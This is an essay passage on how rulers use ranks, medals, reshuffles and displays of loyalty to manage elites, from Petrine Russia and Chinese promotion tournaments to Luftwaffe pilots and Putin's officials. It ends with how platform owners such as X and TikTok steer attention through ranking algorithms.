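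Peter enforced the ranking with fines. Anyone who claimed a place above his grade at court or in church owed two months' salary, as did anyone who gave up his place to a person of lower grade. Whoever reported the offence received a third of the fine. Friends could ignore these rules at private gatherings.

Old families adapted well because they had the education and connections to rise quickly. The historian Brenda Meehan-Waters found in *Autocracy and Aristocracy* (1982) that they still dominated the top four grades in 1730. That year, a small council of great nobles offered the throne to Anna, Peter's niece, on condition that she share power with them. Other nobles feared rule by a few families more than they feared an empress, and with their support she tore up the conditions. The nobles failed to unite against the monarch, but resentment of the leading families could have divided them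 even without competition over grades.

Later rulers relaxed the duty to serve. Anna limited it to 25 years in 1736, and in February 1762 Peter III ended compulsory service in peacetime. But Guards officers still helped his wife, Catherine, overthrow him less than five months later.

Many Russian nobles kept serving after 1762 because rank still determined how others treated them and a lot of estates were too small to live on. Peter III had ended compulsory service but kept the Table of Ranks, whereas the Qing abolished the examinations, so the effects of one reform are weak evidence for the effects of the other.

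Catherine then gave up some of the crown's control over promotion. In 1767 she made promotion in the civil grades nearly automatic after seven years, so officials could advance by waiting instead of pleasing her. In her charter of 1785, she gave nobles provincial assemblies and guaranteed that they could not lose their status without a trial by their peers. People who had competed for rank as individuals now held it by right and could meet as a group.

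### Promotion tournaments in the Communist Party

China's Communist Party also controls officials' promotions through a ladder of ranks, and economists have asked whether officials rise by making their regions' economies grow. In a *promotion tournament*, officials compete on results and the party promotes those who outperform the others. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied 254 provincial leaders who served between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in any single year.

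A tournament gives officials a reason not to help one another. Zhou argued in 2004 that a leader who helps a neighbouring province grow also helps a rival, which could explain why officials blocked trade across provincial borders and built factories that their neighbours already had. But these officials are competing for power as well as standing, since the winner gets a bigger job.

Later research found that connections mattered more than Li and Zhou's results suggested. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) studied how members of the party's Central Committee rose in rank and found no evidence that the party rewarded economic growth at any of its congresses since the reforms of the late 1970s. Education, success in collecting revenue and ties to top leaders did help. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that growth helped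 provincial leaders more if they had previously worked with one of the country's top leaders. Perhaps leaders are more willing to promote an able official they trust to stay loyal.

*Does Performance Matter?* (2018), by Landry, Lü and Duan, reports that economic growth was more strongly linked to promotion among county officials than among their superiors. The party may therefore run its fairest contests among people who pose little threat to its leaders. But the evidence is uncertain even at the lower levels. Michael Wiebe (2024) reanalysed studies of officials who ran prefectures, the level above counties, and found that the link between growth and promotion was not robust.

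The best sign that the ladder strains ties among rivals comes from selection to the Politburo, the party's small ruling body. In *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, Fisman, Shi, Wang and Wu (2020) found that a candidate who shared a home town or college with a sitting member was 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to be selected, after allowing for differences between cities and colleges. The penalty was larger when the sitting member was junior, which suggests that members of the same faction were competing with each other and that ambitious officials may most want to keep out people with whom they share ties.

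The party has also kept the right to change how it evaluates officials. In 2013 it told its personnel departments to stop judging local officials mainly by economic growth, and officials who had spent years pursuing growth had no way to object.

### When climbers make common cause

The Ming emperors had less freedom, because the books on which they tested their officials also described how an emperor should behave. In the 1580s the Wanli emperor wanted a favourite younger son to succeed him. His officials insisted on the eldest, as custom required, and kept protesting for about fifteen years even though he dismissed and punished many of them. In 1601 he gave in. The protesters had competed for degrees and posts all their lives, but they had read the same books, and men who passed the examinations in the same year often remained allies. Duindam writes that Chinese administrators in general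 were highly deferential to the emperor and could always face severe punishment, yet as a group they dominated the government.

In Russia, shared service helped produce an armed revolt. In December 1825, officers led about 3,000 soldiers onto a square in St Petersburg and refused to swear loyalty to the new tsar, Nicholas I. Nearly all the leaders were nobles, and many had met in the guards or in the wars against Napoleon. Their careers had given them friends they trusted and soldiers to command. But most officers stayed loyal, and Nicholas crushed the revolt in a day.

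A rank ladder seems to bind people to a ruler while they expect to rise and have no comparable way to rise elsewhere. Once they believe they earned their rank under known rules, they also have a claim against the ruler, because losing it then looks like a broken promise, not just a lost favour. They can press that claim together if climbing has also given them shared beliefs, lasting friendships or command of troops. A ruler could weaken the claim by making promotion more arbitrary, but people would then have less reason to spend fifteen years preparing for it.

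## What medals, reshuffles and displays of loyalty do in modern armies and dictatorships

Historians of Versailles and Edo have to judge the effects of competition for rank from a few famous cases, in which many things changed at once. Modern armies and governments kept records of who received which honour and when, and some of those records also show what the recipient's colleagues did next. They provide good evidence that recognition changes behaviour, even when people risk their lives for it. Evidence that recognition stops an elite from removing its ruler is much harder to find.

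### How pilots reacted to a comrade's honour

During the Second World War, the German armed forces issued a daily bulletin on the radio and in the press. It mostly described the fighting, but occasionally it praised a soldier by name, for example for shooting down his 150th aircraft. It named fewer than 1,800 of the 18 million men who served. A mention briefly reached a huge audience, but unlike a medal, it wasn't something the soldier could wear.

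Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022), in *Killer Incentives*, studied how a pilot's mention affected other pilots who knew him. They compiled monthly records for 5,081 German fighter pilots who had each shot down at least one aircraft. Pilots in the same squadron face the same weather and enemies, so they tend to do well or badly together whether or not anyone receives an honour. The study therefore followed the mentioned pilot's former squadron mates, who were by then flying in other squadrons.

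In a normal month, these men shot down 0.7 aircraft each, and 2.7% of them dropped out of the records, mostly because they died. In a month when the bulletin named their old comrade, they shot down 1.4 aircraft each, and 4.1% dropped out. Part of the increase came from heavier fighting, since mentions were more common in busy months. After allowing for the month, the front, the squadron, the type of aircraft and the pilot's own record, a comrade's mention was still associated with about 0.4 extra victories and a 75% higher risk of dropping out.

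Ager and colleagues checked whether these pilots were just having a good run at the same time as their old comrade. They found pilots with very similar records whom the bulletin could have named but did not, and the former comrades of those pilots showed no such reaction. The table compares the two groups of former comrades and separates the best pilots from the rest.

| Effect of a former comrade's mention | Best fifth of pilots | Other pilots |
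|---|---|---|
| Extra victories per month | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Risk of death, capture or disabling injury | No clear change | 2.6 times as high |

Rivalry led the best pilots to score more victories, while the others mostly took more risks. Surviving logbooks for 14 pilots suggest that they also flew more combat missions. These made up 50% to 60% of their flights before the mention and more than 75% just afterwards.

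The rivalry was personal, and pilots reacted most when the bulletin named an old comrade who had also grown up nearby. They did not react especially strongly when it named a stranger from their home region. Hopes of promotion can't easily explain this difference, because a stranger's mention would have hurt a pilot's chances just as much as a comrade's.

The rivalry could also harm the air force. During the Battle of Britain, Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had almost the same number of victories when the air force's commander, Hermann Göring, called Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings. Mölders agreed to go only if Galland stayed on the ground for those three days, and Göring accepted. Ager and colleagues cannot say whether the mentions helped the air force overall, because it also had to train replacements for the men who died.

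These results are strong evidence that visible rank makes people use up their resources competing. But a ruler who wants to keep governors harmless needs them to waste those resources, and the pilots used theirs to fight the ruler's enemies. The study also did not measure whether rivals trusted each other less.

### Climbing from one medal to the next

The Knight's Cross was one of Germany's most coveted decorations. Soldiers wore it around the neck and joked that a man who badly wanted one had a sore throat. The air force set informal targets for how many aircraft a pilot had to shoot down to earn it. The target was initially 20, but commanders changed it as conditions changed. Higher grades had higher targets, and at one point the third grade required 250. As more men reached the top grade, the regime added new grades above it, until there were five.

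*Never Enough* (Bursztyn, Rawcliffe and Voth, 2026) uses the same pilots to test whether people try harder as a medal gets closer. A simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the effect. A pilot reaches 20 victories, or any other total, by shooting down aircraft, so the months just before will look unusually successful. To correct for this, the paper measures the rise in victories before arbitrary totals that earned nobody a medal and subtracts it from the rise before the real targets.

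In the raw records, a pilot approaching the first medal scored about 12 victories more than usual. Nearly half of that increase would be expected before any victory total, with or without a medal. The other 6.4 victories are the estimated effect of the medal, which is large given that the median pilot shot down three aircraft in his whole career. Victories fell sharply once pilots reached the target, though some of the fall may have come from the speaking tours on which the regime sent new medallists, rather than from reduced effort. Victories rose again, by an estimated 7.3, as pilots approached the second medal.

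Together, the first two medals led to an estimated 3,000 to 5,600 extra victories, or 5% to 10% of the total. Approaching a medal did not measurably increase a pilot's risk of death, capture or serious injury, although the estimates are compatible with an increase of about a third. Most pilots who got close to a medal were exceptional, and Ager and colleagues had also found no clear rise in risk among the best pilots.

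The medals had less effect on pilots who already had prestige. Bursztyn and colleagues measured prestige by combining a noble title, the rank of squadron commander and a different decoration, the German Cross. Pilots who scored higher on this measure increased their effort less as they got close to earning a medal. This fits the idea that a grantor has less influence over people with independent standing, but only the noble title was independent of the regime, since the armed forces gave out the other two.

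The Knight's Cross also lost value as more men received it. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a fashion losing its appeal as it spreads. A pilot who received the first grade ten places after another was, on average, about two places lower in ability. New pilots were not getting worse over the same period, so a shortage of talent alone does not explain the decline. Adding a grade helped to restore interest. The pilots who cared most about medals shot down about 0.3 more aircraft a month for two months after a new grade appeared, even though most of them were far from earning it. When an honour becomes too common, a ruler can therefore revive interest by adding a higher grade, though that grade will also become common over time.

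The high command also had limited control over which achievements brought prestige. In 1943 it introduced a points system that gave extra credit for attacking Allied bombers, which had become a serious threat. Pilots resisted because they thought fighting enemy fighters was the real test of skill. Under the new system, the number of aircraft a pilot had shot down predicted his medals as well as it had before.

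### Who gets the awards, and what experiments add

*Flying with the Stars* (Szakonyi and Finkel, 2023), a study of 2,898 of the Soviet Union's top wartime fighter pilots, found that performance counted for more than loyalty to the party in deciding who received honours. But officials also gave special publicity to successful pilots from non-Slavic minorities, hoping to win support for the war among groups whose loyalty they doubted. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival and needed good pilots, so the results may not apply to a peacetime ruler who fears able generals more than foreign armies. They still show that an honour can be meant to influence the people watching rather than the person who receives it.

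In wartime, people who receive honours differ from those who do not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the honour. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning awards, or the opportunity to win them. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia. They were more likely to keep contributing than similar newcomers who received nothing, and the effect lasted for a year. Most people on the site knew them only by a pseudonym, so the award could do little for their careers.

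Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011), in *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, hired students for a database project and offered some of them a congratulatory card for the best performance. These students did about 12% better than the others. But Ager and colleagues cite research by Malmendier and Tate in which star chief executives performed worse after winning major awards.

Wikipedia editors and students lose little by quitting, and none of them could overthrow the person giving the award. Research on cabinet ministers is more relevant to the problem a ruler faces, but it measures job changes rather than honours.

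### Moving officials instead of dismissing them

In July 2023 the president of Niger, Mohamed Bazoum, decided to dismiss the commander of the presidential guard. Two days later the commander overthrew him. Baturo and Olar (2026) use this case in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* to illustrate the danger of dismissing powerful people. Someone who expects to lose everything has a reason to strike first, and colleagues who fear being dismissed next have a reason to help.

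A ruler can instead move people between posts. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight chiefs of the security police between 1994 and 2020. Two went on to run the Security Council, two became ambassadors, two took over important state companies, one became defence minister and one retired. Each man lost the contacts and subordinates that came with his old post, but nearly all kept a place in the elite.

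Baturo and Olar studied whether rulers stay in office longer when they remove ministers or when they move them to other posts. They collected cabinet lists for each year from 1967 to 2020, covering 402 authoritarian leaders in 109 countries. In an average year, 22% of a cabinet's ministers left and 18% changed posts.

Leaders who dismissed more ministers were more likely to lose office the following year, while those who reshuffled more were less likely to. The estimated risk rose from 6.5% at the lowest rate of dismissals to 23.5% at the highest, and fell from 12% at the lowest rate of reshuffles to 4% at the highest. A change of ordinary size has a much smaller effect. By the paper's main estimates, dismissing an extra tenth of the cabinet raises a leader's odds of losing office by about 17%, and moving an extra tenth to other posts lowers them by about 14%.

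Leaders do not choose between dismissing and reshuffling ministers at random, and a leader in trouble may dismiss people because of the trouble. Baturo and Olar allowed for protests, failed coups, economic conditions and the type of regime, and the results held. If some hidden difference between leaders explained the results, these practices might also predict which leaders die naturally in office, but neither did. The way they counted changes could also bias the results, because they treated a minister who left and later came back as reshuffled, and leaders who last longer have more time to bring people back. Counting all such departures as dismissals did not change the main findings. Still, the evidence for a reliable association is stronger than the evidence for a cause.

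After a failed coup, dismissals were no longer associated with a greater risk of the ruler losing office. A ruler who has just survived one knows much better whom to remove, and those who stay may see the dismissals as punishment for the plot rather than a threat to everyone.

Coup attempts were about 4.5 percentage points more likely with more dismissals, but reshuffles had no clear effect on them. Leaders who reshuffled stayed in power longer, but this study does not show that they did so by preventing coups.

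Reshuffling officials is also only partly about status. A new post can change an official's rank, but it also changes their budget, staff, contacts and sometimes the troops they command. Baturo and Olar could not separate these effects because they had no measure of how prestigious each post was. In their view, reshuffling has benefits because officials stay loyal when they expect to remain in the elite, and constant moves stop them from building a base of their own. This explanation does not rely on rivalry for honours.

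This insecurity differs from the kind in the five links, because the official's post is insecure but his membership of the elite is fairly safe. Mobutu reshuffled his cabinet in Zaire about 60 times, and ministers learned that they could come back even after serious failures. One foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, was sentenced to death in 1977 and was foreign minister again by 1979. Mettam described something similar at the court of Louis XIV, where nobles kept the peace because they could expect a reasonable share of royal favour.

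Russia under Vladimir Putin follows the same pattern. Between 1999 and 2017, there were about 12 moves a year between posts among the top 150 to 170 officials, while about seven officials a year left, mostly to retire. Sergey Naryshkin moved six times, and his posts included minister, chief of staff of the presidential administration, speaker of the lower house and head of foreign intelligence.

### What Russian state awards look like

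Russia also hands out many honours. Meduza's *The honorable offspring of Putin's pals* summarises a ranking of the people who had received the most state awards, at least half of them from Putin or Dmitry Medvedev, who was president from 2008 to 2012. The top 50 had at least six awards each, and their average age was 75. A nuclear physicist came first with 12, and several of the country's most powerful security officials had nine each.

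Many of these awards came on birthdays. The singer Lev Leshchenko received the four classes of the Order for Merit to the Fatherland at 60, 65, 70 and 75, and the politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky received three of them at 60, 65 and 70. Relatives of the elite also received awards, including the wives of two of Putin's associates and the sons of several others. People have little reason to compete for an award they can expect on their next big birthday, so these awards look more like signs of belonging to the elite than prizes in a contest.

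Sergei Shoigu could also reward people without waiting for President Putin, although Putin could always remove him from his post. Shoigu created 25 medals and insignia as emergencies minister and another 54 as defence minister, more than any other Russian or Soviet leader. One marked the fiftieth anniversary of a civil defence magazine. A medal for taking part in military operations in Syria went to members of parliament and a group of circus performers.

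Some awards also come with money or property. A Hero of the Russian Federation receives free medical care, a plot of land, an extra monthly payment and relief from utility bills. These benefits could matter a lot to an ordinary soldier, but they would matter little to the billionaire Arkady Rotenberg, who became a Hero of Labour for building a bridge to Crimea.

The ranking leaves out most people in the army and intelligence services because their awards are often secret. A secret medal may still please its recipient, but it cannot make their rank *common knowledge*. A list of awards also cannot show whether the awards made anyone more loyal, since powerful people might receive them because they are already powerful.

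An honour can also be a gift that the recipient feels obliged to repay. Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova that depends on Russian support, created an Order of Friendship in 2012 and gave it mostly to influential Russians. *Transnistria's Order of Friendship* argues that the Transnistrian government hoped they would use their influence on its behalf. If so, the government was using the award to gain allies rather than to make recipients compete.

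### Competing for the ruler's attention

When awards arrive on schedule, officials who want to get ahead need something scarcer, such as the ruler's attention. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Putin's deputy chief of staff Sergei Kiriyenko built a system of forums, festivals and staffing competitions where lower officials could meet the president. Officials who can't stage such events have to attract attention in other ways. Riddle's *From Technocrats to Trolls* gives the example of Kirill Dmitriev, a financier and diplomat who began challenging Western leaders on social media and posting caricatures of them.

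Some of this competition harms other people. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes Russian officials competing to propose repressive laws and actions to prove their loyalty. Putin did not have to order a judge to impose heavy fines on Memorial, an organisation that preserves the memory of Stalin's victims, because she and other officials could work out what the regime would like.

Praise is an easier way to compete, but it is not very convincing when a disloyal official can offer it as easily as a loyal one. The political scientist Victor Shih studied how Chinese officials get around this problem in a 2008 article on "nauseating displays of loyalty". According to the summary of his argument in *Excessive Loyalism and Russian Regional Governors* (Libman and Heckenthaler, 2023), officials may praise a particular leader so extravagantly that they embarrass themselves in front of everyone else.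 The embarrassment makes the praise believable, because an official who has lost the respect of others has fewer other people to turn to for support. On this reasoning, flattery could lead to a self-inflicted *loss of independent standing*.

Libman and Heckenthaler tested whether Russian governors behave this way. In 2018 the government raised the retirement age, which about nine in ten Russians opposed. Putin kept his distance from the plan for as long as he could, so governors had little to gain from the public by defending it. A Russian research group scored each governor's response from 0, for cautious doubt, to 5, for full support. The governor of Omsk scored 0 for saying that officials should listen to the public and to experts. The head of the Altai Republic scored 5 for saying that everyone should welcome the chance to work as long as their health allowed. This went further than the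 government, which had defended the change only as necessary.

Of the 79 governors in the study, 27 openly supported the plan. Libman and Heckenthaler looked for two possible motives. If governors wanted to prove their loyalty, the strongest supporters should have been those with the most reason to fear dismissal, such as older governors, former businesspeople and temporary appointees. If they wanted attention, the strongest supporters should have come from regions that Moscow tends to overlook.

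The results supported the second explanation. Governors of small and distant regions were more enthusiastic, while the signs of insecurity did not predict enthusiasm. This counts somewhat against the claim that insecure rank drives people to compete. But 79 cases is a small sample, and age or career only roughly indicates how insecure a governor feels. Small and remote regions may also differ in other ways that affect what their governors say.

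Officials who go out of their way to praise the ruler seem to be rewarded for it. Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup (2025) studied such officials in *Playing the Sycophant Card*, and Baturo reports the rewards in a summary of the research, *Putin's 'yes men'*. He also asks why more officials don't join in, and suggests that lying makes many people uncomfortable even under a dictatorship.

If flattery is rewarded, it can escalate. When ten governors all call a new policy wise, the ruler can't tell from this which of them is most devoted, so one governor calls it historic to stand out. Once the others copy the word, a governor who wants to stand out has to call it the greatest policy in the nation's history. The praise grows, but the governors' relative positions stay the same. As in a Tullock contest, an agreement to hold back would probably not last.

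Rulers find excessive displays of loyalty hard to stop. Libman and Heckenthaler point out that punishing people for such displays may also discourage ordinary loyalty. Officials can rarely be sure where the limit is, and a ruler who wants them to show initiative has a reason to leave it vague.

### What flattery costs the ruler

In 1959 Aleksey Larionov, the party leader of the Soviet region of Ryazan, promised to triple its meat production. The government rewarded his promise with the Order of Lenin, one of the country's highest awards, before he had delivered the meat. To keep his promise, Larionov had much of the region's cattle slaughtered. Meat production collapsed the next year, and peasants whose animals he had taken refused to work on the collective farms. The affair later became one of the official reasons for removing the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

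Some Soviet leaders had doubted the promise from the start, but once Moscow had publicly honoured Larionov, anyone who questioned his figures would also have been questioning the people who gave him the medal. An early award can therefore make bad news harder to report, as well as encouraging people to make promises they cannot keep.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, describe another way rulers lose access to the truth, one that doesn't involve flattery. In their model, a ruler relies on an adviser to say whether the regime is in danger. The adviser can report honestly, or hide the danger and hope to do well under the next government. Egorov and Sonin use the model to explain why a ruler might prefer an adviser who is bad at the job.

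Suppose the regime is in danger 20% of the time, and a good adviser reads the situation correctly 95% of the time. When this adviser sees signs of danger, the chance that the danger is real is

0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 83%.

If the adviser now tells the ruler that all is well, the ruler will probably fall, so betrayal is tempting for anyone with friends in the opposition. A poor adviser, who is right only 60% of the time, can be only 27% sure from the same signs that the danger is real. Betrayal would probably fail and the adviser would lose the job, so the poor adviser tells the truth. But the poor adviser misses 40% of real dangers, compared with 5% for the good one.

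Repression leads rulers to choose less competent advisers. A ruler who has crushed opponents is more likely to be executed after losing power, so he fears betrayal more and places more value on loyalty. Over time, he ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble", surrounded by people who are loyal because they know too little to plot. They suggest this helps explain disastrous decisions such as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The evidence they cite for that case is largely anecdotal, and a model can show only that the process is possible.

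Competitive flattery could make a ruler even less likely to hear bad news. A capable adviser who has publicly called a policy brilliant will find it awkward to report that it is failing, and a ruler who promotes people for praise may pass over those who would have reported it. A contest that keeps officials busy trying to please the ruler could therefore make it harder for the ruler to see a coup coming.

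### Why there is so little evidence about coups

The studies of pilots measured effort in great detail, but not whether medals made anyone more loyal to Hitler. Baturo and Olar measured coup attempts, but not honours. Libman and Heckenthaler measured what governors said in public, which may differ from what they would do if the president looked weak. So there is strong evidence that honours make people work harder, but the claim that honours prevent coups still depends mostly on theory and on historical cases with several possible explanations.

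Medals motivate officers, but they can also make them famous, and a famous officer is more dangerous if he turns against the ruler. In the German armed forces, even high-ranking officers had to salute a private who wore the Knight's Cross. Such a prestigious honour can give its holder a following of his own, and taking it back is awkward for a ruler who has told the whole country that the man deserved it.

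A better test would compare officers who narrowly earned a medal with officers who narrowly missed it, and see which of them later joined plots. Targets like those for the Knight's Cross could make this possible, because officers just above and just below a target have similar records. But few officers join a coup, and those who do try to leave no trace unless it succeeds. Researchers would probably need records from many armies, and the governments most worried about coups are unlikely to share theirs.

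## How control of ranking algorithms can allocate attention

On most large social media platforms, a ranking algorithm orders the posts each user sees, and the company that runs it can change the rules at any time. Someone whose posts suddenly reach a million readers may not know who was responsible or why, whereas a medal comes with a ceremony that tells people who awarded it and roughly why.

Plenty of widely seen people are despised, so attention does not guarantee status, but nobody can admire a person they have never come across. Platforms also show follower counts, view counts and badges, which work more like medals because anyone who looks can see that the holder ranks high.

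### How X builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, "For You". According to the description that X (2026) released with the code, the system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the platform. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from people the user has blocked. A machine-learning model then uses the record of what this user has liked, answered and shared to estimate how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in about fifteen ways, from liking it to reporting it. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

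score = sum of (weight × probability of the reaction)

The system adjusts the scores, for example by lowering those of authors who appear repeatedly, then sorts the posts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A final filter removes spam and violent material.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the ranking weights that X published in August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a share by copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234. The weights apply to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react in each way, and a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report. Some users concluded from the list that one report cancels 468 likes, and X corrected them the next day.

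Suppose two of the five governors post on the same morning. Governor A explains a plan to repair bridges, and Governor B insults a neighbour. For one reader, the invented predictions are:

| Reaction | Weight | Chance for A | Points for A | Chance for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
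| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.120 | | 0.127 |

The insult ranks first. If the company lowers the weight on replies from 5 to 4, A's score falls to 0.116 and B's to 0.107, so the post about bridges ranks first even though neither governor has changed a word. The company could also leave the weights alone and multiply the scores of all A's posts by 1.1, which raises this one to 0.132 and also puts it first.

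X's real system includes multipliers too. The August version multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the user did not follow its author, so the post had to score a third higher to rank equally with one from an account the user followed. This favours people who already have a following. Another rule helped authors with fewer than 1,000 followers by lifting their new posts to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, at least for some users.

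### Where an owner can intervene unseen

Labelling particular authors is a more precise way to help one person than changing a weight, which affects everybody who writes in the same style. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, readers found a label called "author_is_republican", although Fortune (2023) reported that the code did not show how the company used it. Another label marked posts by the owner, Elon Musk. The company said it used these labels only for statistics, and it removed them.

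Filters can lower a person's reach even more quietly. Antipov explains that posts with certain safety labels remain visible to the author's followers but disappear from recommendations to strangers. The author still gets replies from the usual people but stops gaining new readers. Some items also enter the feed after ranking, as the developer's guide *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* points out, so even a neutral scoring formula would not by itself determine what appears near the top.

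An owner could also change which posts the system gathers for ranking, or the data used to train the model to predict reactions. Users would find this especially hard to detect, because a feed that leaves someone out looks much like the feed of a user who isn't interested in that person.

Frequent routine changes also help hide deliberate ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted after the 2023 release that platforms often adjust their weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's code by a user, Mick, records four changes to the weight on "not interested" between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. In July 2026 the company gave more prominence to people who follow each other (Hutchinson, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, 2026). The same month it fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with accounts that users had not chosen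 to follow (MediaPost, *X*, 2026). A user whose audience shrank that July would have had trouble telling whether a policy or a fault was the cause.

X has become more open. With the August release, it began testing a tool that shows some users which labels have limited their reach. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company as wanting people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair". The tool gives monthly totals for accounts that post at least ten times a month, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

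Publishing the code makes a crude boost riskier for the company, since an employee or outside reader might find it. But outsiders still can't check that the published code is the code that runs. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the 2023 release as heavily redacted, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar complaints about a January 2026 release. The August release was much fuller, though Mick found that a later version still lacked at least one switch affecting the ranking. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to compare the running system with the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

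### Why a small push can last

Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. One song will usually end up well ahead, but which one is a matter of chance. If the website's owner secretly adds one download to the first song at the start, that song has a three-in-four chance of finishing ahead, and on average it will end up with two thirds of all downloads, however many people come later. If each song already has 100 downloads, adding one raises the first song's expected share only from 50% to 50.2%. A boost is therefore most useful before anyone has built up a following.

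*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), now usually called the Music Lab experiment, tested how much difference real listeners' own tastes make. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

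Seeing download counts made popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. Both effects were larger when the website listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. "Lockdown," by the band 52metro, ranked 26th in the independent group, which saw no counts, but first in one of the groups that did and 40th in another. Watts later wrote that a song in the independent group's top five had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a group that saw counts. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

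Those rankings were accurate, but a platform's owner might want to falsify them. In a second experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs kept at least some of their false rank, because new visitors downloaded what seemed popular. But the very best songs climbed back over time, and people who saw false counts downloaded less music overall. A platform that promotes unappealing people may likewise lose some of its audience, though findings about free songs by unknown bands may not apply to politics.

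Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested whether success leads to more success on working websites in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). They gave money to randomly chosen projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, signatures to petitions, favourable ratings to product reviews and awards to productive Wikipedia editors. On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects they funded attracted another donor, compared with 39% of those they did not fund. The share of petitions that gained further signatures rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of editors who received another award rose from 31% to 40%.

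Larger gifts did little more than small ones. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that arbitrary advantages matter less for inequality than many researchers had thought. This suggests that an owner would struggle to create a star through such gifts, but could still decide which of many similar newcomers gets started. The experiments also tested one-time gifts, while a ranking algorithm can favour the same person every day.

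### Manual promotion on TikTok

TikTok's staff could choose a video and push it into users' feeds until it reached a set number of views, a practice they called heating. Emily Baker-White revealed it in *Forbes* in January 2023, using internal documents and interviews with employees. According to one document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok confirmed the practice and said it promoted some videos to vary what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in US feeds.

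Those two figures can both be right. If 0.002% of videos received 1% of views, they averaged about 500 times as many views as videos overall. This estimate is rough because the figures may cover different countries and dates.

TikTok's hidden promotion of selected videos, known as "heating", is about as well established as any case of its kind, because leaked documents describe it and the company has confirmed it. It also shows that people other than a platform's owner can use its power to promote. TikTok used heating to court influencers and brands, but some employees heated their own accounts or those of people close to them, and one such account received more than three million views. The comte d'Armagnac did much the same for his clients at the court of Louis XIV, although he had to ask the king.

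### Musk's posts on X

In February 2023, Musk's post about the Super Bowl got about 9 million views, while President Biden's got nearly 29 million. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in *Platformer* that Musk then demanded a fix, and that some 80 engineers worked on it overnight. The engineers multiplied the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, according to employees and documents the reporters consulted. His posts soon filled the feeds of many people, including some who didn't follow him, and he joked about it in public.

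The company never gave a full account, so the case relies on unnamed insiders, but their story fits what users saw. The case also suggests that the need for secrecy limits how large a boost can be, since a factor of 1.1 might have gone unnoticed for years.

Evidence for a later boost is weaker. In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, and reposts by 238%, from around 13 July 2024. That was the day a gunman shot Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump, so many people would have wanted to read Musk's posts that week under any algorithm. Graham and Andrejevic compared him with other prominent accounts, which helps control for changes that affected everyone, but none of those accounts belonged to a billionaire who had just endorsed Trump.

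### Selling the badge

Twitter began putting a blue tick on the accounts of celebrities, officials, journalists and companies in 2009 to show that they were genuine. Because the company mostly gave the tick to people it considered notable, the tick became a mark of status. In November 2022 Musk, who had just bought the company, called this a "lords & peasants system" and offered the tick to anyone for $8 a month. Impersonators bought it at once. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced free insulin, and Twitter suspended sales for a month.

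Twitter removed the old verification badges in April 2023. *The New York Times* had refused to pay and lost the badge on its main account, apparently without much harm to its reputation. People had once campaigned to get the badge, but some now wanted to explain it away. The novelist Stephen King, one of the celebrities who kept theirs, told his followers that he hadn't paid for it.

Besley and Ghatak's model predicts something like this when a grantor sells an honour it can create for nothing. But the sale changed what the tick meant as well as how many people had it, so scarcity can't explain everything. The old badge may also have mattered less than its holders thought. In experiments published in 2019, before the sale, Tavish Vaidya and colleagues found little sign that a tick made people believe a post more.

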